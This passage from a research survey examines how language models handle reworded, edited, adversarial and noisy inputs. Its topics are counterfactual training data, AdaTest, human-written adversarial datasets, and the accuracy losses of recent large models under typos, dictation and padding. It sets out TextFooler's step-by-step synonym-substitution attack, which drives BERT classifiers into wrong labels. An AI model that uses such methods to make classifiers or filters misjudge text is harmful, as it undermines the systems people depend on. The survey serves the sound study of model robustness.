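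Everything the worker leaves alone should then occur equally often with both labels. Models trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Because these words don't express an opinion, workers didn't change them, so they no longer predicted the label in the combined data.

Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT models trained on equal numbers of reviews. One had 3,400 original reviews, and the other had 1,700 originals with their 1,700 edited versions. These are the accuracies, in percent:

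| Test data | Originals only | Originals and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Tweets | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The model may have improved on edited reviews only because it had learned how crowd workers edit. Its gains of about four to five points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are much better evidence that it learned the capability, because nobody had edited those texts.

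The benefit did not extend to inference. Including edited pairs in BERT's training data, with the total held at 8,300 pairs, raised its accuracy on pairs with an edited premise from 44.6 to 64.6 percent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 77.8 to 73.5 percent. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) reports that Huang, Liu and Bowman tested in 2020 whether the edited pairs helped with inference data from other sources and found no improvement.

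Joshi and He attribute the failure to the words that workers left unedited. Suppose a photo caption mentions a lady and her two children, who are eating a pizza. "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the caption. If a worker changes "eating" to "drinking", the sentence contradicts the caption. Every other word, including "two", appears once with each label, so a model that counts words gives all of them zero weight and relies on the verb alone. Given "The three children near the lady are eating something", it predicts entailment because the verb is still "eating". Number matters as much as the verb, but in the training data "two" was no more useful for predicting the label than "lady".

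They also showed mathematically, for a simple linear model, that training on edits to only a small part of the real evidence can make a model worse than training on no edits. Their experiments with RoBERTa had the same result. Each training set contained 1,400 examples, either all ordinary ones or 700 originals and 700 edits of a single kind. The columns show percent accuracy on different kinds of edit, averaged over five seeds.

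| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions, but it lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points compared with training on ordinary examples. Phrase replacement, the broadest kind of edit, did the least harm. On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words also improved accuracy on other kinds of edit, so narrow training doesn't always hurt.

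Joshi and He conclude that the edits need to be more diverse. With the size of the training set fixed, using more kinds of edit raised accuracy on inference data from another source. Asking workers for minimal edits limits this diversity because they tend to reuse the easiest change, such as inserting "not". The edited inference data even strengthened an association between negation and contradiction that other researchers had already observed in existing benchmarks. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a language model to make larger and more natural changes to film reviews. In some settings, these improved a sentiment classifier more than the handmade edits did.

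### Repairing and testing again

Researchers who favour repair reply that these failures come from training on the tests only once. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) describes tests as effectively a form of labelled data, which developers can use to fix a model step by step. It presents AdaTest, the method from Ribeiro and Lundberg's *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022). Ribeiro had also led the work on CheckList.

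AdaTest has two loops. In the testing loop, a person starts with a few tests on one topic. GPT-3 receives about seven of them and proposes up to 150 more. The software runs these on the model being tested and puts those that fail or come closest to failing at the top of the list. The person accepts the valid ones, which go into the next request to GPT-3, so the proposals move towards inputs the model handles badly. One user began with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment classifier correctly labelled negative. A few rounds later, the user had found "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated 94 percent likely to be positive.

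In the debugging loop, the developer fine-tunes the model on an equal mixture of failed tests and original training data, then runs the testing loop again to look for faults the repair introduced. In one example, a model labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After the first repair, it labelled almost everything about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The next round of tests exposed this, and the developer added such sentences to the training data. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept that a test is no longer valid once a model has trained on it. They consider this a small loss, because replacing the tests takes little work.

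Ten people with a background in machine learning tried to find faults in two models, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many faults per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a toxicity detector would flag. They found about ten times as many statements per minute with AdaTest as with a tool that only showed the model's output as they typed. They always used the other tool first, so practice may explain some of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it could explain at most a factor of 2.5.

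To test the repairs, the researchers trained RoBERTa-Large on six topics it had failed, using either CheckList templates or tests from AdaTest. They then measured its percentage accuracy on ordinary data and on a harder dataset for each task.

| Test data | Untreated | CheckList templates | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions, ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| PAWS (questions that share most of their words) | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
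| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent (harder sentiment examples) | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Training on templates lowered accuracy on PAWS by 11.5 points, which supports the warning that a model may learn only the test. AdaTest instead raised accuracy by 9.4 points, to 53.8 percent, which is still only slightly better than guessing between two labels. AdaTest's repairs also fixed untargeted topics in the CheckList suite and rarely broke others, while training on templates often broke them.

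Repeated testing seems to matter more than the variety of GPT-3's sentences. Models trained only on first-round tests also tended to break other topics. Training on thousands of automatically generated counterfactual pairs repaired two topics and broke one, while training on about 250 AdaTest examples repaired 11 and broke none.

The most practical evidence comes from a product team building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find faults and GPT-3 to write training examples. One member then spent about three hours on AdaTest's debugging loop. On two datasets from sources the team had not trained on, the model's F1 scores were 77.3 and 76.5, compared with 65.6 and 66.0 after the team's earlier repairs. This result comes from one team, and AdaTest's developers took part in the comparison.

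These results don't refute Luz de Araujo and Roth's findings, because Ribeiro and Lundberg did not withhold whole classes of behaviour. The topics on which the model improved without training may have been closely related to those it trained on. But the gains on outside data show that a model can learn more than the form of a test from repairs if someone keeps looking for the shortcuts they create.

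### What carries over to current models

Most of these experiments used BERT or RoBERTa, which have at most a few hundred million parameters. A large general model may need fewer examples to learn a behaviour and may already have the capability that a small classifier lacks, so its gains and losses are unlikely to be the same size.

The 2026 RetiJev pilot included a limited check of the same kind on a newer model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model also did well on notes paraphrased by Qwen, which had written none of its training notes. But that test still involved rewording, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle unseen classes of variation, such as typos or dialect.

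*AdaT²* (2026) applies adaptive test generation to a newer kind of system, conversational agents for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. It evaluates whether the tests detect faults deliberately introduced into an agent's policy, but does not evaluate training on those faults. Developers who train on such tests can use Luz de Araujo and Roth's safeguard at any model size by keeping at least one whole class of tests out of training, such as all those that involve dialect.

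## Do adversarial examples expose failures that matter to ordinary users?

AdaTest's users search for inputs that a model handles badly, with GPT-3 proposing candidates. A program can also search on its own, trying one edit after another until the model's answer changes. In 2019, one such program cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86 percent to below 12. Whether this matters to ordinary reviewers depends on whether the altered reviews still deserve their original labels and whether anyone would write them.

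### How TextFooler searches

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced the program, TextFooler. It needs the probability that a model gives to each label, but no access to the model's parameters. It works in four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and rank the words by how much the deletion lowers the probability of the correct label. Skip function words such as "the".
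2. Take the most important word and look up the 50 words with the most similar vectors. Keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence. Discard it if a separate model rates the new sentence as too different from the old one.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the probability most and go on to the next word.

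The ranking in the first step uses this score:

importance of a word = probability of the label for the full sentence − probability without the word

If the deletion itself changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability.

One of the reviews reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Suppose the classifier gives this review a 0.96 probability of being negative. The replacements in the table come from TextFooler, but the probabilities are invented.

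| Word | Probability without it | Importance | Replacement | Probability after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.70 | 0.26 | engineered | 0.78 |
| situations | 0.84 | 0.12 | circumstances | 0.61 |
| totally | 0.88 | 0.08 | fully | 0.47 |
| estranged | 0.90 | 0.06 | not reached | |

After the third replacement, the model's score for "negative" falls below 0.5 and the search stops. The text now describes characters in "engineered circumstances" who are "fully" estranged from reality, and most readers would still take it as criticism.

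These are some of the results for BERT. In the last column, the program replaced the same share of words and chose them at random, but it still looked for the most damaging synonym for each.

| Task | Accuracy before | Words replaced | Accuracy after | Accuracy after, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 16.7% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 22.0% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
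| Inference | 89.4% | 18.5% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

Choosing which words to replace therefore accounts for between two thirds and five sixths of the damage. The last column approximates a user with an unusual vocabulary better than the column before it, but it still overstates the risk, because users don't pick the synonym that hurts the model most.

### Is the altered sentence still a fair test?

An adversarial example reveals a mistake only if the original label still applies. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 film reviews and 100 inference pairs, each in its original and altered form. The labels for the two versions agreed for 92 percent of the reviews and 85 percent of the pairs. People also rated the altered reviews very similar to the originals, averaging 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

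Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, considered it too lenient to ask people whether two sentences are similar, because sentences that differ in only a few words look similar even if they mean different things. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4. Sentences altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28. In half of them, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which was arguably correct.

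Morris and colleagues then raised the required similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected edits that introduced a grammatical error. Under these stricter rules, people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. The attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the search finds an edit that changes the model's label.

| Data | Success rate, original rules | Success rate, tightened rules |
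|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference, photo captions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference, several genres | 95.1% | 14.8% |

An attack with a 10.6 percent success rate lowers a classifier's accuracy from 86 percent to about 77 percent, instead of to below 12 percent. Most of this difference came from the rule on word similarity. Removing only that rule raised the attack's success rate on short film reviews back up to 52.9 percent.

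Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because a method can score higher by searching better or by accepting worse synonyms. TextFooler reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack, an older method. Under identical rules, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, although it made many times more queries to the model.

Such strict thresholds also reject valid edits, so some of the drop in attack success occurs because the search has few edits left to try. The failures that remain are hard to excuse. One BERT classifier correctly labeled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labeled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

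*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study of this question. It used nine word-replacement methods to attack sentiment classifiers, then showed original and altered reviews to 378 people without telling them which were which.

| | Original reviews | TextFooler | All nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| People gave the correct label | 88.8% | 85.9% | 71.9% |
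| People thought a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.60 |

For two of the methods, people gave the correct label only 55.4 percent of the time, little better than guessing, so many of the classifier's supposed mistakes were probably reasonable labels for spoiled text. People's accuracy on TextFooler's examples was not significantly lower than on the original reviews, so most of those examples do show real classifier mistakes, though on sentences that readers often find odd.

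That seems to contradict *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which concluded that between 96 and 99 percent of the attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning. But the researchers judged individual word replacements and calculated from these how often a whole attack would preserve meaning. One bad synonym can change the meaning of a review without changing whether it is favourable. Whether the correct label stays the same is therefore the better test for a sentiment classifier, while preserving meaning is a more appropriate standard for translation or question answering, where the output depends on every detail.

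### Rare inputs and many users

Researchers who defend adversarial search argue that the worst case shows what a model relies on, even if users don't write the kind of sentences TextFooler generates. If a plural "s" can reverse a classification, the classifier doesn't rely firmly on "skip", and this weakness may affect sentences that nobody has searched for. Rare faults also matter at scale. If one message in a million triggers a fault, the fault occurs 100 times a day in a service that receives 100 million messages a day.

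An adversarial search shows that a failing input exists, but not how often users would send one, if they ever would. Many of these inputs are also specific to one model. Jin and colleagues gave BERT long film reviews that TextFooler had altered until an older network misclassified them. BERT got 90.2 percent right, compared with 90.9 percent on ordinary reviews. On inference pairs altered to fool another older system, it got 67.7 percent right, compared with 89.4 percent normally, so those failures carried over more often. A fault specific to one model still affects that model's users, but it is poor evidence that a kind of language is difficult for models in general.

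### Training against the search

In adversarial training, developers run the search on their training examples and add the altered sentences, with the original labels, to the training data. Jin and colleagues did this with BERT and then attacked it again. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5 to 18.7 percent on film reviews and from 4.0 to 8.3 percent on inference:

film reviews: (18.7 − 11.5) / (86.0 − 11.5) ≈ 10% of the gap closed

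inference: (8.3 − 4.0) / (89.4 − 4.0) ≈ 5% of the gap closed

Even this small gain may not be dependable. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on short film reviews, averaging over five random seeds. They trained one set of models with 7,382 examples from TextFooler and another with 825 from their stricter version, then attacked the models with both programs. Neither kind of training made a significant difference. On ordinary reviews, TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy and the stricter ones slightly raised it. False labels are a plausible reason, since a model trained on a review that calls a film "baffling" but is still labelled "positive" can learn to treat criticism as praise.

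Hauser and colleagues had more success against these attacks. Training on data similar to the attacks prevented many adversarial examples, and adding a processing step after training brought the success rates of leading attacks below 5 percent. But a defence built around synonym replacement may not help with typos or dialect. There is little evidence on natural text, and FreeLB, the related method that alters word vectors instead of words, brought slight gains at best.

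### What a certified guarantee covers

A search that finds no harmful edit doesn't prove that none exists. A certified guarantee does prove this, for one input and a fixed set of edits. Suppose each of ten words in a review has five permitted synonyms. Counting the original words, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. Interval bound propagation, which Morris and colleagues mention as a way to guarantee robustness within a set edit distance, avoids trying them one by one. It calculates a range that contains every value each number inside the model could take under any permitted edit, and carries these ranges through the layers to the output. If the score for "negative" can't fall below 1.2 and the score for "positive" can't rise above 0.9, no combination of the permitted synonyms will change the label. The proof doesn't cover edits outside the list, such as a missing synonym, a typo,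 a new word order or a dialect phrase. It also doesn't establish that the original label was right, or that the listed synonyms keep the meaning. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the values the model produces, so the method can fail to certify a safe input.

### People as adversaries

People can also search for failures, and they can write new sentences instead of editing old ones. To build the Adversarial NLI dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave paid writers a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and asked them to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. Writers saw the model's prediction after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the examples that the model had misclassified.

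After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and invited writers to attack it. In the first round, 18.3 percent of the hypotheses led to confirmed model errors. The share fell to 8.1 percent in the second round and was 8.6 percent in the third, which introduced passages from news, fiction and other sources. Writers took an average of 199 seconds to produce one confirmed error in the first round and 284 seconds in the third.

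The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, when trained with and without them. The last four rows are from the stress tests that Naik and colleagues published in 2018.

| Test | Trained on existing inference data | Adversarial NLI added |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 24.2 | 48.9 |
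| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 22.4 | 44.4 |
| Ordinary inference, photo captions | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Ordinary inference, several genres | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Stress test: quantities | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Stress test: antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Stress test: negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Stress test: spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The new data greatly improved the model's handling of quantities but didn't help with spelling. The writers had mostly targeted weaknesses other than language variation. In a sample of 500 examples per round, 58 percent required reasoning or outside facts, and 27 percent involved numbers. Some examples did depend on wording. One writer fooled the model by saying that someone "laid waste to" a journalist who, according to the passage, had been assassinated. It is a real weakness that the model didn't connect the two, though few people would describe a murder that way.

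*Dynabench* (2021) extended the approach to a public web platform where people write examples to fool the best current models, in repeated rounds. The rationale is that fixed benchmarks go out of date within a few years, while people can keep finding new weaknesses. It remained unclear whether training on the resulting data improves models on anything except more adversarial data.

### A randomised test

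Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled experiment on this question in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 people to three groups, which wrote questions about the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All received the same base pay, and the first two groups earned a bonus for each question that the model got wrong.

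The researchers then built three training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another contained a random selection of questions from people trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference after training on each set.

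| Test questions | Ordinary questions | Attempts to fool BERT | Successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Written to fool BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| DROP (also adversarial) | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Natural Questions | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |

Training on adversarial data improved scores on adversarial tests and mostly lowered them on the others. The last row matters most for ordinary users, because Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. On these queries, training on attempts to fool BERT worked no better than training on ordinary questions, and keeping only the successful attempts lowered the score by more than six points. Adding each set to the original training data, which came from Natural Questions, narrowed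 the differences but left ordinary questions slightly ahead, at 55.9 percent compared with 54.8 and 53.2 for the other two sets.

The bonus seems to have changed what people asked. BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, so writers who wanted to fool it avoided asking for them. Of 1,130 ordinary questions set aside for evaluation, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among the same number of questions that fooled BERT, the counts were 50 and 159. Training on these questions gives a model less practice with some of the most common kinds of question.

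### Twenty rounds instead of one

This was a single round against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that many rounds would cover more of the language, because writers have to find a new weakness each time developers repair the last one. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten passages and asked only whether a hypothesis followed from the passage. In each round, three separate groups each wrote 550 hypotheses. One group worked without a model, one against a model that never changed, and one against a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

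Researchers wrote about 1,000 test hypotheses on the same passages without consulting a model. Training on ordinary hypotheses gave the best results on this test during the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, training on hypotheses written against the retrained model did best, with 26 percent fewer errors than training on ordinary ones. The best model reached 84.4 percent accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent for people. The adversarial hypotheses were more varied and contained fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the hypothesis guessed the label correctly for 69.7 percent of them, compared with 75.4 percent of the ordinary hypotheses.

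These results are good evidence for persistence because the test hypotheses were not adversarial. But they cover only ten passages, with about 700 training examples each. On two outside inference datasets, training on any of the three kinds of data left the model's accuracy about the same. Wallace and colleagues also estimate that an adversarial example costs about twice as much as an ordinary one. The method is most useful for systems that answer questions about a small, stable set of documents. For a general system, the advantage would depend on collecting similar data for a vast number of passages, which the researchers did not attempt.

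### Search on larger models

The synonym attacks described here targeted BERT and other small classifiers, so their success rates can't be assumed to hold for the large models of 2025 and 2026. TextFooler also requires the probability of each label, so it doesn't work directly on a chatbot that returns only text.

The validity problem has persisted even in tests that don't search for the worst case. Cho and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, for example, produced many false alarms.

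Hallucination-R1, Yu and colleagues' 2026 paraphrasing model, is a closer counterpart to TextFooler because it was rewarded in training for rewording whole questions in ways that made another model fail. Their fine-tuning on paraphrased questions helped with new paraphrases from all four models that wrote the test questions. The benefit therefore wasn't limited to one paraphraser's style, as it might have been with TextFooler's synonyms. But language models wrote all the paraphrases, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users word questions in ways that cause these failures.

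## How sensitive are current large models, and can training remove it?

Large models from 2025 and 2026 still lose accuracy when the wording or format of a question changes, but they seem to lose less than many of their predecessors. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites older measurements in which equivalent prompt formats produced scores up to 76 points apart. The strongest recent models mostly lose less than ten points. How much of this measured loss reflects real sensitivity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

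### Fifteen edits on six benchmarks

Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover exam subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematics (MathQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic (LogiQA). Six edits alter words or spacing. Three pad both ends of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks, three add material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and three are paraphrases by GPT-4o.

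The table shows results for the two commercial models. The first row gives accuracy in percent, and the others give changes in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Function words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 |
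| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Worst padding | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Worst added material | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Worst paraphrase | −0.4 | −5.7 |

In their summary, Romanou and colleagues report only the worst edit in each group. Claude loses 6.5 points and GPT-5 loses 9.3 on the worst word-level edit, compared with 0.4 and 5.7 on the worst paraphrase. Reporting only the worst edit makes the word-level group look worse, because it has six edits and the paraphrase group has only three. Averaged over all the edits in each group, Claude loses 3.2 points on word-level edits and 0.1 on paraphrases, while GPT-5 loses 5.5 and 5.0, so the difference almost disappears for GPT-5.

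GPT-5 also lost at least 3.5 points under every edit outside the padding group, even the one that only put spaces around punctuation. Because the loss was so uniform, part of it may come from something other than the edits, but each condition was run only once, which is too few to tell.

The typos are far denser than in ordinary writing. By default, each word has a 50 percent chance of containing a typo, compared with about 2 percent in Peters and Martins' Reddit posts. The losses vary widely between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5's worst word-level loss ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points.

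Padding hurt some of the open models more. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 78.5 to 62.0 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 43.5 to 21.9 percent. Because the edits affected models unevenly, applying a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases.

### How much of the variance comes from the wording

Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score separates the effect of wording from that of difficulty. With right answers marked 1 and wrong ones 0:

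total variance = variance of the questions' mean scores + mean variance within a question

brittleness score = mean variance within a question / total variance

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four versions.

| Question | Clean | Typos | Reworded | Padded | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
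| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

variance of the means = (0.5² + 0 + 0 + 0.5²) / 4 = 0.125

mean variance within a question = (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125

brittleness score = 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.125) = 50%

Accuracy is the same in every version, so comparing only accuracies would show no sensitivity. The score reflects the changes in the answers to questions 2 and 3 between versions.

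The score doesn't show why a model's answers change. It would still be 50 percent if the four columns came from four runs on identical text. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat the share they attribute to wording as an upper bound. That share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

The 7.5 percent of answers that changed when Hu and colleagues repeated identical questions give an idea of how much of this could be noise. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance, p(1 − p). Disagreement on 7.5 percent of answers therefore implies a within-question variance of about 0.0375. For a model with Claude's accuracy of 78.6 percent:

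score from noise alone ≈ 0.0375 / (0.786 × 0.214) ≈ 22%

The 7.5 percent is not far below the figure for the commercial models, but it comes from smaller models running on different software, and Claude's rate may be lower. A fair comparison would subtract each model's score on repeated, unaltered text from its score on altered text.

### Typing and dictation

Hu and colleagues compared how typing errors and features of dictated text affect five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of school mathematics problems, one set of programming tasks (HumanEval) and two multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept typos out of digits so that the numbers in a problem would not change.

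The table shows changes in percentage points on three of the benchmarks. The last column averages the relative changes over all six.

| Edit | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational speech | −5.7 | −6.2 | −1.6 | −7.4% |
| Prepared speech | −2.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −4.1% |
| Speech, fillers removed | −6.2 | −6.7 | −1.3 | −7.6% |
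| Speech, wording tidied | −6.6 | −6.3 | −1.2 | −7.0% |
| Speech, rewritten tersely | −26.3 | −14.4 | −1.3 | −24.1% |
| Written text, fillers added | −3.4 | −3.0 | −1.9 | −4.4% |
| Adjacent key | −4.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −5.0% |
| Two letters swapped | −1.9 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −2.8% |
| Missing space | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.9% |

Models scored lower on dictated prompts than on typed ones when they had to work out and write an answer. On mathematics and programming, the gap was six to seven points, and every model did worse with dictation. Scores on multiple-choice questions showed no clear difference. Romanou and colleagues' main results come entirely from multiple-choice questions, so they may understate what users lose when they ask for a worked solution.

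Fillers such as "um" explain only part of the loss. Adding them to a written question lowered accuracy, but removing them from a conversational one didn't help. Hu and colleagues read 20 of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to conversational mathematics problems that it had solved in written form. None contained an arithmetic mistake, but in 11 the model had misunderstood or dropped a stated fact.

In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the task is to find how many plays two DVDs have left in total after 356 and 135 plays. Given the written version, the model correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509. In the conversational version, the 1,000-play limit appeared in the middle of a long run-on sentence, and the model applied it to both discs together, calculating 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

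Memorisation doesn't seem to be the main reason for the losses. If unfamiliar phrasing mostly stopped models from recalling answers they had seen in training, the losses should be much smaller on new problems. But the spoken versions lowered accuracy by an average of 9.0 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.1 points on GSM1k, a newly written set in the same style.

Models coped well with a small number of typos. In a further test of two models, accuracy stayed about level until roughly 12 percent of words contained an error, then fell quickly. With an error in every word, it dropped by 30 to 40 points on GSM8K. Several errors in one word lowered accuracy more than the same number spread across several words, probably because readers and models can guess a slightly damaged word from its context. This suggests that Romanou and colleagues' typo test, with errors in about half the words, used much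 harder text than most users write.

### Do surviving tokens explain the damage?

The correlation Hu and colleagues found between tokens kept and accuracy is clearest at the extremes. The terse rewrite kept 52.1 percent of a question's original tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 points. Replacing words with others that sound the same kept 99 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

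Lost tokens may not cause all the damage. A terse rewrite also removes words and moves facts around, and edits that change more of the question keep fewer of its tokens. To isolate the effect of tokens, researchers have to change how the text is split into tokens without changing the text itself.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, fed models GSM8K problems one character at a time. Hardly any of the original tokens survived, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent. Accuracy fell more in smaller models, from 82.8 to 69.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.9 to 24.0 percent for Qwen3-0.6B. A large model can therefore often work with unfamiliar tokens if all the letters are there. Token survival helps predict which ordinary edits will do harm, but it is at best part of the reason they do.

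### A newer model with larger losses

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and four open models on text with one letter changed in 10 percent of the words. Its four benchmarks cover reading comprehension (BoolQ), everyday reasoning (PIQA and HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

GPT-5.4's average accuracy with reasoning mode off fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent when typing errors hit a neighboring key, and to 85.8 percent when letters were swapped. GPT-4o lost 8.0 points with the first kind of error and 6.0 with the second, so the newer model was no more robust on this test. Yang found that GPT-5.5 lost about three points on problems rewritten in African American Vernacular English.

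These losses are surprisingly large, since Hu and colleagues saw little effect at a similar density of typos. One reason is that Zhu and colleagues' edits could also alter numbers. An edit could turn 48 into 84, and a model that correctly answered the altered problem would get no credit. Of the mathematics problems that the open models had solved before letters were swapped, they got 77 percent wrong when the edit involved a number, compared with 33 percent otherwise. Some of the measured brittleness therefore comes from changing the question. But this can't explain the losses on everyday reasoning, where numbers matter less.

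The size of the effect also varied between Zhu and colleagues' experiments. In their main comparison, swapped letters cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8 to 42.0 percent. In a smaller experiment with the same model, benchmark and error rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.2 percent. The smaller experiment used 500 problems, too many for chance to explain the gap between the two drops, so the direction of their results is more reliable than the exact figures.

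### How much is an artefact of the test?

Some researchers suspect that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how tests score answers. A program that looks for an answer in one format will mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes it in another. An edit could then lower the score without affecting the model's understanding.

Romanou and colleagues' results show signs of this. Their program accepted a multiple-choice answer only if the model put the answer's letter in a marked field. When they added worked examples to the prompt and put quotation marks around it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent. Guessing would have scored roughly twice that, so many of the model's outputs probably contained no answer the program could read.

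Differences between studies can also be larger than the effect of typos. Llama 3.3 70B solved 53.8 percent of unaltered GSM8K problems in Romanou and colleagues' tests and 95 percent in Zhu and colleagues'. The teams presumably prompted the model or read its answers differently. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, adding a persona or similar material raised the score by 11.8 points, which would be odd if the tests mainly measured mathematical ability.

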